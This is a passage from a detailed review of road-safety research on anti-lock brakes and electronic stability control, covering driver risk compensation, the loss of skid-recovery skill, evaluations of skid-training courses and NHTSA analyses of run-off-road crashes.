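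Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups had similar overall crash rates but different types of crash. Wilde would expect the similar overall rates. The Munich researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in some conditions.

However, the crashes that ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it seemed to prevent, so it probably still reduced the total harm. The result supports risk homeostasis if the theory means that drivers keep the number of crashes constant, but not if it means that they keep the expected harm constant. The number of crashes can also stay the same without any change in how people drive. Evans found in American crash records that cars with ABS ran into the car ahead less often on wet roads, but were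 hit from behind more often. Someone who stops sooner than the driver behind expects can avoid hitting the car ahead but be hit from behind, without being any less careful.

In the Oslo study, researchers filmed traffic on the way to the airport and matched 213 taxis on the video to questionnaires that the drivers completed on arrival. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle ahead at significantly shorter time gaps than those without it. They did not go faster, but dense traffic may have kept everyone below the speed they would have chosen. Drivers with ABS also wore seat belts less often, but differences between the drivers and their cars might explain that.

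Following more closely can easily cancel the benefit of ABS on a dry road. In the track tests by Forkenbrock and colleagues, ABS shortened stops on dry concrete by about 10 percent. For a car that needs 32 metres to stop from 80 km/h without ABS, that saves about 3 metres, which the car covers in 0.14 seconds at that speed. If the driver follows more than 0.14 seconds closer, the safety margin is smaller than it was without ABS. However, the Oslo taxis were not assigned at random, so the drivers with ABS may have been people who followed closely anyway.

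### Two American studies of everyday driving

NHTSA wanted to know whether faster driving explained the rise in run-off-road crashes among cars with ABS. Mazzae and colleagues measured the speeds of 7,464 vehicles from bridges over four Ohio highways and used their number plates to find out which had ABS. Vehicles with ABS averaged 112.5 km/h, about 0.6 km/h faster than those without. The difference was about the same on wet roads as on dry ones, although ABS is more useful in the wet.

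In a sample this large, a gap of 0.6 km/h is unlikely to be chance. But the newest cars went about 1.5 km/h faster than older ones, and newer cars were more likely to have ABS. When the researchers accounted for the car's age, the site and the road surface, they found no significant effect of ABS. They also reported no effect among the faster cars alone, although their table shows a statistically significant effect among cars travelling at least 1 to 4 mph above the speed limit. The evidence therefore rules out a large general increase in speed, but not a small increase among people who already speed. The team measured speeds only in daylight on divided highways, and usually not in rain.

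Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent 12 commuters identical Chrysler saloons for two months, with ABS working in one month and disconnected in the other. The drivers thought they were helping to test recording equipment. When they received each car, they were told whether it had ABS as part of a list of features, much like a salesperson's.

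When driving above 55 mph, drivers averaged 104.8 km/h with ABS and 105.1 km/h without it. Acceleration, steering, lane changes and overtaking did not differ significantly either. The average gap to the car ahead was slightly longer with ABS, the opposite of the Oslo result, but the distance sensors had failed for half of the drivers. The measurements were precise enough to show that drivers aged 18 to 25 went about 5 km/h faster than those aged 40 to 60.

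The experiment gave drivers little reason to adapt. They activated ABS only 17 times, usually on a bump or a rough patch of road, and only one case looked at all like an emergency. A month may also have been too short to change their habits. Eight of the 12 said their own car had ABS, so they may have brought habits from it into the month they drove without ABS. The study is good evidence that telling people about ABS does not change their driving straight away, but it cannot rule out a slow change over years.

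### The missing measurements for ESC

There seems to be no comparable study of everyday driving with and without ESC, and the ABS results are an imperfect substitute. Drivers may notice ESC less than they notice the pulsing pedal of ABS, but a driver who does notice it has a reason to take bends faster.

Crash studies do not fill this gap, because they do not record how long each driver has had ESC. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn argue that adaptation could even make ESC look better than it is. Most researchers do not know how far cars with and without ESC travel, so they estimate this distance from a type of crash that ESC should not affect, often rear-end crashes. They then compare the ratio of skidding crashes to rear-end crashes in the two groups.

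Suppose cars without ESC have 100 skidding crashes and 100 rear-end crashes, and an equal number of cars with ESC have 60 and 100. The ratio of skidding to rear-end crashes falls from 1 to 0.6, which correctly suggests that ESC prevents 40 percent of skidding crashes. If drivers with ESC also follow too closely and have 120 rear-end crashes, the ratio falls to 0.5. ESC now appears to prevent half of skidding crashes, although the total for cars with ESC has risen from 160 crashes to 180. Researchers can reduce this error by including only cars that were hit from behind in the rear-end count, but af Wåhlberg and Dorn note that many researchers do not report which cars they counted.

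If drivers adapted over time, longer studies would be expected to find smaller benefits. In one combined analysis, the length of a study did not significantly predict its result, though the studies differed too much in other ways to settle the question. *Trust, Experience and Behavioural Adaptation to In-Vehicle Technology*, by Dorn and af Wåhlberg, compares American fatal crash trends with the spread of ESC. Crashes fell less than earlier estimates of its benefit implied, which Dorn and af Wåhlberg attribute partly to adaptation and partly to careful drivers having bought the first cars with ESC. But national crash trends also depend on the economy, phone use and enforcement, so they are weak evidence for either explanation.

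### Why surveys and measurements disagree

The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a few drivers could be taking much more risk without it showing clearly in an average. If the one in seven Canadian drivers who reported a lasting change all drove 5 percent faster, and nobody else changed, the average speed would rise by only 0.7 percent, or about 0.8 km/h at the speeds on the Ohio highways. That is close to the 0.6 km/h difference that the American team could not distinguish from the effects of car age and location.

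Drivers' mistaken beliefs about whether their car has ESC would make the difference even harder to detect. In Sweden, about 90 percent of drivers with ESC and at least 35 percent of those without it believed they had it. If that belief makes people drive 2 km/h faster, the average speeds of the two groups would differ by at most 1.1 km/h. Researchers would get a better answer by grouping drivers by whether they believe they have ESC as well as by whether they do.

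The surveys and measurements also covered different situations. Vadeby's drivers imagined a flooded road with ESC in mind, while those in Ohio were driving on a divided highway and probably not thinking about their brakes. Drivers might go faster with ESC only in heavy rain or snow, which would barely change their average speed but could greatly affect their safety. To find out, researchers would have to record the same drivers on slippery roads over several winters.

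### How much faster drivers would have to go

A break-even calculation shows how large the adaptation would have to be. Assume that ESC cuts fatal crashes by 40 percent, the middle of the 30 to 50 percent range that SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, gives for fatal single-vehicle crashes of ordinary cars. Assume also that fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of speed, a common rule of thumb. If every driver multiplies their speed by k, the benefit disappears when:

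(1 − 0.40) × k⁴ = 1

k is then the fourth root of 1/0.60, which is about 1.14. Drivers would have to go 14 percent faster, or about 102 km/h where they used to drive at 90. Wilde counted risk per hour rather than per kilometre, which lowers the figure to about 11 percent because faster drivers also cover more distance in an hour.

The result depends on how much the systems reduce crashes. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn's average reductions are 35 percent for all fatal crashes and 17 percent for all crashes reported to the police. Total crashes rise less steeply with speed than fatal crashes do, so the last row of the table is based on the square of speed instead.

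| Assumed benefit of ESC | Crashes rise with | Speed increase that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% fewer fatal crashes | fourth power of speed | 9% |
| 35% fewer fatal crashes | fourth power of speed | 11% |
| 40% fewer fatal crashes | fourth power of speed | 14% |
| 50% fewer fatal crashes | fourth power of speed | 19% |
| 17% fewer police-reported crashes | square of speed | 10% |

All of these increases are far larger than any measured with ABS. Even if ABS caused the whole 0.6 km/h difference in Ohio, fatal crashes would rise by only about 2 percent. If only one driver in seven adapted, those drivers would have to go about 55 percent faster to cancel a 40 percent benefit for everyone.

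The calculation overstates the benefit of ESC in one respect, because the 40 percent reduction applies only to single-vehicle crashes, while higher speed makes other crashes more likely too. If single-vehicle crashes were half of all fatal crashes and ESC prevented no others, it would reduce fatal crashes by 20 percent overall. A speed increase of about 6 percent would then cancel that reduction.

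The fourth-power rule also describes average speeds across ordinary traffic, and it can fail badly on a slippery bend. In the earlier example of a snowy bend with a limit of 98 km/h, a driver who used to take it at 90 km/h reaches the limit by going only 9 percent faster, and the car leaves its lane at 14 percent faster.

Drivers can also take more risk without speeding up. They might follow more closely, look away from the road more often, or drive in snow when they would once have stayed at home. Driving would have to increase by 67 percent to cancel a 40 percent cut in crashes per kilometre. An increase that large is implausible over a whole year, but it could happen on the few days when the roads are icy.

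### Trust in systems that drivers can see working

Drivers can come to rely more on newer driver assistance systems as they gain experience with them. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviews 59 studies of systems that control both steering and speed while the driver supervises. Most of the relevant studies found that drivers trusted these systems more as they used them. In one of them, by Dunn and colleagues, experienced users were nearly twice as likely to do something else, such as use a phone, with the system on as when driving manually. Less experienced users tended to do so less.

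Drivers may rightly trust a system more once they have learned that it is reliable, so the review examines whether their trust matches what the system can do. In a study by Walker and colleagues, driving on real roads lowered people's trust in the system's ability to handle rain, darkness or a deer crossing the road, even though they had not met all of these on the drive. But a survey by Zhang and colleagues found that people who had used Tesla's Autopilot for longer trusted it more than its abilities justified.

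Knowing more about a system did not reliably keep people from trusting it too much. In a Canadian survey by DeGuzman and Donmez, drivers who believed they understood their system trusted it more, but their scores on a test of what it could actually do were unrelated to their trust. Owners knew no more about such systems than people who had never used one.

These findings apply only partly to ESC. The review warns against relying too heavily on them even for more advanced versions of the systems studied, and ESC resembles those systems much less than the advanced versions do. ESC does not steer the car along the road or free the driver to pick up a phone, so it gives drivers less opportunity to stop paying attention.

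Drivers also have less chance to discover the limits of ESC than those of lane centring. On an ordinary trip, a driver may see lane centring perform poorly on a sharp curve or faded markings and learn to watch it there. In simulator experiments by Lee and colleagues, trust fell after a failure and tended to recover after a period without errors. An ESC driver may go years without noticing an intervention, and if the first few succeed, the driver has no reason to doubt the next one. The 90 percent of informed Canadian owners who trusted ESC in an emergency were right about most emergencies, but few could have learned from experience which ones it cannot handle.

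## Whether drivers lose, or never learn, the skill of catching a skid

Drivers could also come to rely on ESC because they forget how to catch a skid or never learn. How much this matters depends on how hard the skill is and how many drivers had it before ESC.

### What the driver has to do

When the tail slides out, the driver has to notice the rotation, countersteer by about the right amount, and straighten the steering as the car straightens. The driver often has only a second or two to do all of this.

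In the earlier example on snow, the sideslip angle grew by about 8 degrees per second. To stop the front tyres from pushing the nose further into the bend, the driver has to point the front wheels roughly where the car is travelling, by turning them through about the sideslip angle. If the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels, a driver who responds after half a second needs about 60 degrees of countersteering, and one who responds after a full second needs about 120. The return is even more demanding, because if the sideslip angle shrinks by 20 degrees per second, the driver has to unwind the steering wheel at 300 degrees per second.

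Steering in the right direction but too late can make a skid worse. Suppose a car is swinging from side to side and reverses its rotation every second. A driver who steers against the rotation with a delay of 0.2 seconds opposes it 80 percent of the time. With a delay of half a second, the steering adds to the rotation as often as it opposes it, and with a delay of 0.7 seconds, it mostly makes the swings bigger.

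Mastinu and Plöchl (2022), in *Safe vehicle handling, in any situation?*, put this delay into a simple model of a driver:

δ(t + τ) = k<sub>p</sub>e(t) + k<sub>d</sub>ė(t)

The driver looks at a point ahead of the car. The error e is how far that point lies from the intended path, and ė is how fast the error is changing. After a delay of τ seconds, the driver turns the front wheels to an angle δ that depends on both. The constants k<sub>p</sub> and k<sub>d</sub> set how strongly the driver reacts to e and ė, respectively.

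In this model, every car has a critical speed above which the driver cannot hold a straight line because the smallest wobble grows. This loss of stability is called a Hopf bifurcation. In one version of the model, the critical speed was 122 km/h for a car that oversteers and 177 km/h for one that understeers. The understeering car would have settled by itself at any speed if the driver had held the steering wheel still.

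Below the critical speed, the driver can recover from a small disturbance, such as a gust of wind, but a large one starts swings that grow. Giacintucci, Della Rossa and colleagues (2024), in *Time delay effects on vehicle-and-driver stability*, calculated the largest disturbance the driver can correct on a straight road and in a bend. This limit gets smaller as the car approaches its critical speed. ESC does not remove the limit, since some runs in Mastinu and Plöchl's simulator tests at 150 km/h still ended out of control with ESC on.

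Mastinu, Previati and colleagues (2024), in *How Drivers Lose Control of the Car*, found the same kind of instability with people in driving simulators and then on a test track, and identified the delay in the driver's steering as the main cause. They accept that nobody yet has an accurate mathematical model of a driver, so the critical speeds are only illustrations. But their tests make it hard to dismiss the basic finding that a driver's own corrections can turn a disturbance into a loss of control.

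Experience seems to help most after the first movement of the steering wheel. *Performance of Driver-Vehicle System in Emergency Avoidance* (1977) found that experienced and inexperienced drivers made the same initial movement when avoiding an unexpected obstacle, but the experienced drivers controlled the car more steadily afterwards. *Definition of simulated driving tests for the evaluation of drivers' reactions* (2014), a simulator study in which 48 young adults each went through eight to ten sideways skids, also suggests that reaction time is only part of the skill. Reaction times differed significantly in 28.5 percent of possible pairs of drivers, while the size of the second peak in their steering differed in 35.2 percent.

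In *Effects of experience and electronic stability control on low friction collision avoidance*, Markkula, Benderius and colleagues (2013) found that novice and experienced drivers differed in their first reaction. They put 48 truck drivers in a simulator, where a car cut in and braked on a road that had become slippery without looking any different. Novices collided more often, mainly because they started to steer later. The researchers suggest that novices may have been less ready to steer around an obstacle at all.

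The experienced drivers in these studies had driven for years on ordinary roads but had not necessarily practised skids. Part of the skill of catching a skid may therefore come from everyday driving, which drivers still get in cars with ESC.

### The deskilling argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic argument that automation can leave people unable to do the job it took over. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an operator watches an automatic process and takes over when something goes wrong. Applied to cars, her argument is that ESC removes drivers' practice at catching slides, so their skill fades, but they must still handle the skids that ESC cannot, which are the hardest.

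Most drivers had little practice at catching a skid even before ESC, so the system has not taken much away. NHTSA noted that the average driver has no experience near the limit of grip. A driver in a mild climate may go years without a slide, and when one happens, it ends too quickly for the driver to learn much from it.

ESC takes more practice away from people who drive on snow. Someone who commutes on packed snow in a car without ESC may feel the rear of the car slide several times a week and learn to correct it without thinking. Professional drivers also have more practice to lose, because they spend many more hours on the road. Europe began to require ESC on new heavy trucks only in 2014, so many truck drivers must have learned to handle a sliding truck without it.

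There is good evidence from other fields that unused skills fade. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites research in which cockpit automation eroded airline pilots' fine motor skills. Bainbridge wrote that people first lose their sense of how strongly to act and when. A plant operator who is out of practice can overcorrect and make the process oscillate around its target, much as a driver who straightens the steering too late sends the car into a second skid.

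Drivers who have caught slides every winter for 30 years may keep the skill for a long time, but ordinary drivers never learned it. More relevant to them is another concern Bainbridge reported, that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Someone who learns to drive today may never feel a slide that the car does not correct, even in a country with long winters.

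The claim about the hardest cases fits ESC least well. A plant's automatic controls may hand the whole process to an operator who has only been watching, but a driver with ESC has been steering all along, and ESC keeps braking individual wheels during the skid. Even an expert driver could not stop many of the skids that ESC cannot, because the tyres have too little grip.

Lost skill matters more when ESC has failed, when the driver has switched it off, or when someone used to ESC borrows an old car without it. In these cases the tyres may have enough grip for a good driver to save the car. Such cases are probably rare for most people, but a driver who covers long distances on ice is more likely to face one.

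Bainbridge herself wrote that a failure that develops within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and a skid develops that fast. People can handle slightly slower failures if they have practised their response until it is automatic, but keeping it that way takes frequent training on a realistic simulator, which few drivers will ever get.

### What happened when the Nordic countries taught it

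The Nordic countries tried teaching skid recovery on a large scale. Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, measured accident risk after the different parts of Norway's two-phase driver training. The slippery-road course in the second phase raised men's accident risk for a couple of years and had no such effect on women. A slippery-road course in the first phase made no difference to either group's risk. A second-phase course on driving in the dark lowered men's risk, so the increase seems to have come from something about the slippery-road course rather than from extra training in itself.

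Finland made a skid course compulsory in 1990. Researchers sent a questionnaire to 41,000 randomly chosen new drivers, half licensed in 1989, before the change, and half in 1990. Three-quarters replied. The researchers found no effect on accidents on slippery roads, for either men or women. The two groups drove in partly different winters, which could hide a small effect, but a large benefit would probably have shown.

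Courses for professional drivers did no better. Christensen and Glad (1996) studied a Norwegian slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles. In a simple comparison, drivers who had taken the course had a significantly higher accident risk than those who had not. A comparison of each group's risk on slippery and dry roads also pointed to an increase, as did a statistical model of who had accidents, but neither result was significant. The comparison of road surfaces is more convincing than the simple one, because a generally careless driver should have more accidents on both surfaces. The evidence of harm to professionals is therefore weaker than the first result suggests.

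The International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2014) opposes all such courses. It cites a combined analysis of six studies of skid training and similar courses, all of which found more crashes among trained drivers. The increase was 12 percent for car drivers and 45 percent for ambulance drivers. The analysis covers few studies, and the Federation gives no margins of error. It also lists Finland among the countries where skid training did harm, but the survey of 41,000 drivers does not support this. SWOV's *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?* concludes more cautiously that the compulsory courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland had either no effect or a bad one.

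In an American experiment, skid training showed no large safety benefit. De Winter and Kovácsová (2016), in *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement*, describe how researchers in Georgia randomly assigned more than 16,000 secondary school students to a 70-hour driving course, a 20-hour course or no course. Only the long course covered skid control. In their first six months of driving, students who had completed the long course and got a licence had 10.2 crashes per 100 drivers, compared with 10.1 after the short course. This is limited evidence about skid training, because the long course also covered alcohol and spotting hazards, and Georgia has little snow.

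### Overconfidence and other explanations

The usual explanation is that a short course raises drivers' confidence more than their skill. SWOV argues that such courses are too short to make countersteering automatic, yet people leave them believing they have mastered it. They still believe this after the skill has faded.

Gregersen, in *Training to Counteract Skid Accidents*, called for research into why short courses had no effect, and later tested in Stockholm the explanation that they made drivers overconfident. Each driver trained for 30 minutes. One group practised braking and swerving to become as skilful as possible. The other did exercises designed to show them that their ability in an emergency was limited and unpredictable. A week later, the first group rated their own skill higher than the second group did, although the two groups performed equally well.

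Random assignment makes this good evidence that practising a manoeuvre can make people overconfident. But the experiment did not measure crashes, and greater confidence does not always lead to more of them. New drivers who had taken the Finnish course were more confident and less afraid of slippery roads than those who had not, yet had no more accidents on them.

Trained drivers may also have more crashes simply because they drive on ice more often. Suppose a third of a new driver's crashes happen on slippery roads. If the risk per kilometre stays the same, the driver would have to cover 36 percent more distance on such roads to have 12 percent more crashes overall. That is a big increase, but possible for someone who used to stay at home when it snowed. This driver would be driving no worse than before, and would be able to make more trips in return for the extra risk.

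### Later courses, and training with ESC on

Later courses put less weight on handling a skid and more on avoiding one. Before this change, *Conflicting goals of skid training* (1996), a Nordic study of the older courses, compared how much importance students and instructors gave to anticipating a skid and to controlling the car.

In July 1999, Sweden replaced its compulsory skid training with a broader course on risk. A survey of 1,403 learners aged 18 to 24, some before the change and some after, found that those on the new course thought they had learned more about alcohol, drugs and fatigue, but less about slippery roads, ABS and traction control. Swedish learners still have to drive on a skidpan, an artificially slippery track, but Sharing Sweden's *Skidpan training to prepare for Swedish winter roads* describes this as part of a course in risk awareness.

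In Norway, Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) evaluated a skid course adapted to four types of young driver, from sensation seekers to safety seekers. It had no significant effect on accidents or on confidence. But with only 169 students, the study was too small to detect a modest change in accidents. If one in ten students had an accident, there would be about 17 accidents, and a 12 percent change would be a difference of two.

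According to SWOV's *What is the effect of skid courses?*, newer courses that focus on prevention do not appear to make drivers less safe, although people who have taken one seem less inclined to avoid slippery roads.

Students who train with ESC off learn to countersteer, while those who train with it on can learn to keep looking and steering along the road, to recognise the noise and tug of an intervention, and to see that the car still runs wide if it enters a bend too fast. Training with ESC on seems better suited to the cars people now drive, particularly since ESC can respond to countersteering as if the driver wanted to turn the other way. But a student who repeatedly sees ESC bring the car back under control could also come to trust it too much. De Winter and Kovácsová think that skid training matters less as ESC becomes more common, but they say it is unknown whether learners should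 experience ESC at work. They cite no trial that compares the two kinds of training.

### What sixty Australian drivers said

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios's study used telephone interviews with 60 Australian drivers aged 19 to 78. Loss of driving skill is one of its four themes, along with a changed sense of risk, less attention to driving, and changes in how people respond to warnings. Each driver's car had at least three assistance systems from a list that included adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and rear-view cameras, but not ESC, ABS or traction control.

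Parking was the skill that people most often said they had lost. One driver said, "I can't imagine parking without the rear-view camera," and another described his wife's trouble with a loan car that had no camera. Some had lost a habit more than a skill. Drivers used to blind-spot warnings would see no warning in a car without the system and assume that the lane was clear. A driver who switches from a car with ESC to one without it could make the same mistake on a wet roundabout.

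Interviews like these can reveal changes that researchers might not have thought to measure, but they cannot show how much skill anyone has lost. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios did not test anyone's driving. They acknowledge that people may misremember or describe themselves too kindly, and that only one person coded the interviews.

Self-reports would be even less reliable for skids than for parking. People park every day, so they notice at once when they struggle without a camera, but a driver who can no longer catch a skid has no reason to notice until the car is sliding. The Stockholm drivers misjudged their skill only a week after practising it, so a driver who last felt a skid ten years ago is unlikely to judge their own skill well.

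### Drivers who learned with ESC and without it

None of this research compared how well drivers who learned with and without ESC control a skid. The early Norwegian and Finnish studies could not have, because their drivers learned before ESC went on sale. The claim that ESC is producing a generation of drivers who cannot catch a skid is therefore plausible but untested, as is the assumption that the previous generation could catch one.

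A skidpan test comparing drivers who learned with ESC and those who learned without it would not settle the question. ESC is now compulsory on new cars in the European Union, so Europeans who learned without it are mostly older and have driven for longer. They might well steer more steadily for that reason alone, as the experienced drivers did in 1977.

A fairer test would randomly assign new drivers to spend their first winter practicing on the same closed track with ESC either on or off, since driving without it on public roads would be too dangerous. Both groups would then face an unexpected skid without ESC at the end of the winter and again two or three years later. The first test would show whether drivers learn less with ESC, and the second whether those who learned the skill still have it.

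## Anti-lock brakes and the rise in run-off-road crashes

Crash records point to harm from ABS, whereas nobody has yet shown that ESC leaves drivers less able to catch a skid. Cars with ABS had more fatal run-off-road crashes than similar cars without it, which surprised engineers because ABS had done so well on test tracks. Kahane and Dang summarise NHTSA tests in which expert drivers made 494 straight-line emergency stops with four-wheel ABS, and the car never rotated. With ABS disconnected, the same cars rotated in 72 of 88 stops on a very slippery wet surface, 11 times by more than 45 degrees.

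*Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars* (Kahane, 1994) gave the first official American estimate. It compared cars from the first two model years with ABS to the same models from the last two years without it. Fatal run-off-road crashes were 28 percent more common with ABS, and nonfatal ones were 19 percent more common. The largest increase was in rollovers and sideways impacts with fixed objects such as trees and poles, which usually follow a complete loss of control. Fatal crashes of these two types rose by a combined 40 percent.

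ABS also seemed to prevent deaths. Fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 27 percent, and fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads fell by 24 percent. These reductions offset the rise in fatal run-off-road crashes, leaving a net effect close to zero. Kahane urged caution because both the increases and the decreases were unusually large for such a system. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found a 28 percent rise in fatal run-off-road crashes when it studied the years 1993 to 1995.

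Three studies published between 2000 and 2002 found that the increase was no longer statistically significant, which suggested that the problem had gone away. Kahane and Dang were not convinced, because the estimates still showed an increase and the studies covered too few crashes to distinguish a small increase from chance. The studies also made no allowance for air bags, which many models gained at about the same time as ABS. Air bags prevent deaths in frontal crashes, so the studies credited ABS with some of the lives that air bags saved.

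### Comparing cars with and without ABS

Kahane and Dang used 38,251 records of cars in fatal crashes from 1995 to 2007, about ten times as many as the 1994 study used. They chose 60 models that had either gained or lost ABS, and compared each model's two model years before the change with the two after it. On average, 7 percent of the cars in one group had ABS and 88 percent in the other. They left out three popular sports models, including the Ford Mustang, because their drivers run off the road unusually often.

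To allow for how much each group of cars was on the road, the researchers compared run-off-road crashes with a control group of crashes that ABS could hardly affect. In these, the car was parked, barely moving, hit from behind, or not at fault on a dry road.

| | 7% of cars with ABS | 88% of cars with ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Control crashes | 5,467 | 5,808 |
| Run-off-road crashes | 4,784 | 5,435 |
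| Run-off-road crashes per control crash | 0.875 | 0.936 |

These counts include a correction for air bags. For example, air bags prevent about a quarter of deaths among belted drivers in head-on impacts. If such a driver was the only person killed in a car with an air bag, the crash counts as 1.33 crashes, the number that would have been fatal without the air bag.

The ratio in the last row is 1.069 times as high for the second group, an increase of about 7 percent. That is the effect of raising the share of cars with ABS from 7 to 88 percent. To estimate the effect of going from no ABS to ABS in every car, Kahane and Dang used this formula, in which R is 1.069:

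increase = (R − 1) / (0.882 − 0.068R) = 0.069 / 0.809, or about 9 percent

To check whether chance could explain the effect, the researchers split the records into ten random groups, calculated the effect in each, and measured how much the results varied. They repeated this with eleven different random splits and used the middle estimate of the variation. This gave 90 percent confidence bounds of 3 and 15 percent. A range calculated this way should contain the true effect nine times out of ten. The whole range is above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

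The control group may be biased, because Evans found that cars with ABS were hit from behind more often on wet roads. If so, the true increase is larger than 9 percent, and the benefits of ABS in other crashes are smaller than they appear.

### Where the increase occurred

The increase was concentrated on slippery roads, where ABS is most likely to act.

| Fatal crashes of passenger cars | Change with ABS | 90% confidence bounds |
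|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | −1% | −4% to +2% |
| Run-off-road, all roads | +9% | +3% to +15% |
| Run-off-road, wet, snowy or icy roads | +34% | +20% to +50% |
| Sideways into a fixed object, wet, snowy or icy roads | +85% | +49% to +130% |
| Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −13% | −20% to −5% |
| At-fault collisions with other vehicles, wet, snowy or icy roads | −12% | −20% to −3% |

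On dry roads, fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 4 percent, which could easily be due to chance. ABS looks better when less serious crashes are included. It reduced all police-reported crashes of passenger cars by 6 percent, and at-fault collisions with other vehicles on slippery roads by 37 percent.

The increase might have come from other changes to the cars, such as more powerful engines or a sportier image. To check, Kahane and Dang divided the cars into four groups: General Motors models that had ABS by 1993, other makes that had it by then, models that gained it later, and models that lost it. In every group, run-off-road crashes on slippery roads were 21 to 39 percent more common with ABS, so a fault in one early design is unlikely to explain the increase.

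The models that lost ABS are a useful check because their newer cars were the ones without it. However, the cars with ABS in this group had unexpectedly few control crashes, so Kahane and Dang compared crashes with the number of registered cars instead of with control crashes. By that measure, cars with ABS had higher rates of all five types of crash examined, including collisions with other vehicles on slippery roads, which ABS reduced in the other three groups. Something besides ABS may therefore have raised their crash rate, which makes the evidence from this group weaker than it looks.

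### Surprising drivers in a simulator and on a track

NHTSA suspected that drivers were steering off the road in emergencies. A car with ABS still responds to steering during panic braking, so a driver can steer it off the road. The theory was plausible because in an earlier simulator study of cars without ABS, over 70 percent of drivers tried to steer while the wheels were locked.

McGehee, Mazzae and colleagues (2000), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake Systems Research Program Task 5, Part 1*, compared 80 drivers with ABS and 40 without it in a moving simulator in Iowa. The simulator used brake hardware from a real Ford Taurus, so the pedal pulsed as it would in the car. The drivers believed they were judging how realistic the simulator was. After several kilometres of country road, a car waiting at a junction on the right pulled out and blocked half of their lane when they were 2.5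 or 3 seconds away, driving at about 72 or 89 km/h.

All 120 drivers both braked and steered. Those with ABS turned the steering wheel less to get around the other car, an average of 125 degrees compared with 192. Four of the 80 drivers with ABS left the road completely, compared with four of the 40 without it, which is twice the rate. Drivers without ABS also had five of the six partial departures. ABS was active in all four complete departures by drivers who had it, so some of them may have steered off the road as the theory describes. The numbers are too small to show that ABS kept drivers on the road, but they don't support the idea that it sent more of them off.

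In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003) repeated the scenario on a test track with 245 people who said they had never activated ABS. The car that pulled out was a foam panel covered with a full-size photograph of a car. 192 people drove at 72 km/h on dry asphalt, and 53 drove at 56 km/h on a wet, slippery surface. About 90 percent said the car pulling out had startled them.

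| Drivers who hit the other car | Without ABS | With ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, high grip | 43% | 31% |
| Track, dry | 45% | 38% |
| Track, wet | 100% | 58% |

The difference on the dry track was not statistically significant. Most drivers there braked too gently for ABS to matter. The difference in the simulator became significant only when the researchers accounted for each driver's actual speed.

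On the wet track, the percentages imply that all 17 drivers without ABS hit the foam car, compared with 21 of the 36 with it. The drivers were about 39 metres from the junction when the car moved and travelled about 22 metres before braking, which left about 17 metres. By a rough calculation, stopping would have taken about 62 metres with the wheels locked, when the friction coefficient was 0.2, and about 31 metres even at the surface's peak coefficient of 0.4. Drivers who braked that late could avoid the car only by steering around it, which is nearly impossible with locked front wheels.

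The wet track probably exaggerated the benefit of ABS. Tyres lost half their grip on it when they slid, far more than they do on most roads. In NHTSA's earlier tests, ABS shortened stops by 43 percent on this type of surface, but by only 14 percent on ordinary wet asphalt or concrete.

Five drivers on the track left the road at least partly, three with ABS and two without. About twice as many people drove with ABS, so these counts don't suggest a higher rate with it. The two who left the road completely both had ABS and were on dry asphalt. One, a woman, steered sharply left around the foam car and drove off the far side of the junction. Her ABS activated only after she had left the road, while she was steering back. The other, a man, turned the steering wheel 197 degrees to the right and then braked. He hit the back of the foam car, drove over a collapsible stop sign and came to rest beside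 the road.

Mazzae and colleagues concluded that ABS was not to blame in either case. That is convincing for the woman but less so for the man, whose ABS was active for almost three seconds while the car was turning right. Without ABS, his front wheels might have locked and the car might have gone straighter. He would still have hit the foam car, but he might have stayed on the road.

### What the experiments could not test

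Neither experiment could have detected an increase as small as the one in the crash records. Suppose 10 percent of drivers without ABS leave the road, as in the simulator, and ABS raises that share by a third. Among 80 drivers, about 11 would leave the road instead of 8, a difference that chance could easily create or hide. The increase would have been even harder to detect on the track, where departures were much rarer.

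The scenario also represented only one way of leaving the road. Mazzae and colleagues point out that many run-off-road crashes happen when a driver takes a bend badly, is drowsy or has been drinking. Their drivers were sober and drove a straight approach at no more than 72 km/h. The team also had to disregard what drivers did after hitting the foam car, so it learned little about how they would have regained control. For safety, the track had no soft verge or drop at its edge, either of which can turn a small departure into a rollover. The simulator reproduced only a high-grip road, although the increase in crashes was mainly on slippery ones.

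### Releasing or pumping the pedal

Drivers used to ordinary brakes might have pumped the pedal or released it when it began to vibrate. From 1995, NHTSA, carmakers and insurers ran campaigns that told drivers to keep pressing the brake, and millions of people gained experience with ABS. Fewer such mistakes could explain why the increase in run-off-road crashes fell from 28 to 9 percent.

The experiments provide good evidence against the idea that a pulsing pedal startles drivers into releasing the brake, at least when an obstacle appears suddenly. Nobody in the simulator released the pedal when it began to vibrate, and the researchers saw nobody on the track lift off in surprise or pump the brakes. Half of the drivers on the dry track had practised emergency braking beforehand, but those on the wet track had not. On the wet track, 44 percent of drivers with a strongly pulsing pedal hit the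 foam car, compared with 72 percent of those with a gentle one. The difference was not statistically significant, but one would expect the opposite if the pulsing frightened people. Watching a video about ABS did not reduce crashes in either experiment.

Pedal misuse also fits poorly with the other crash figures. Drivers who release the brakes on a wet road should hit the car ahead more often, but ABS reduced these collisions even in the early years, when drivers knew least about it.

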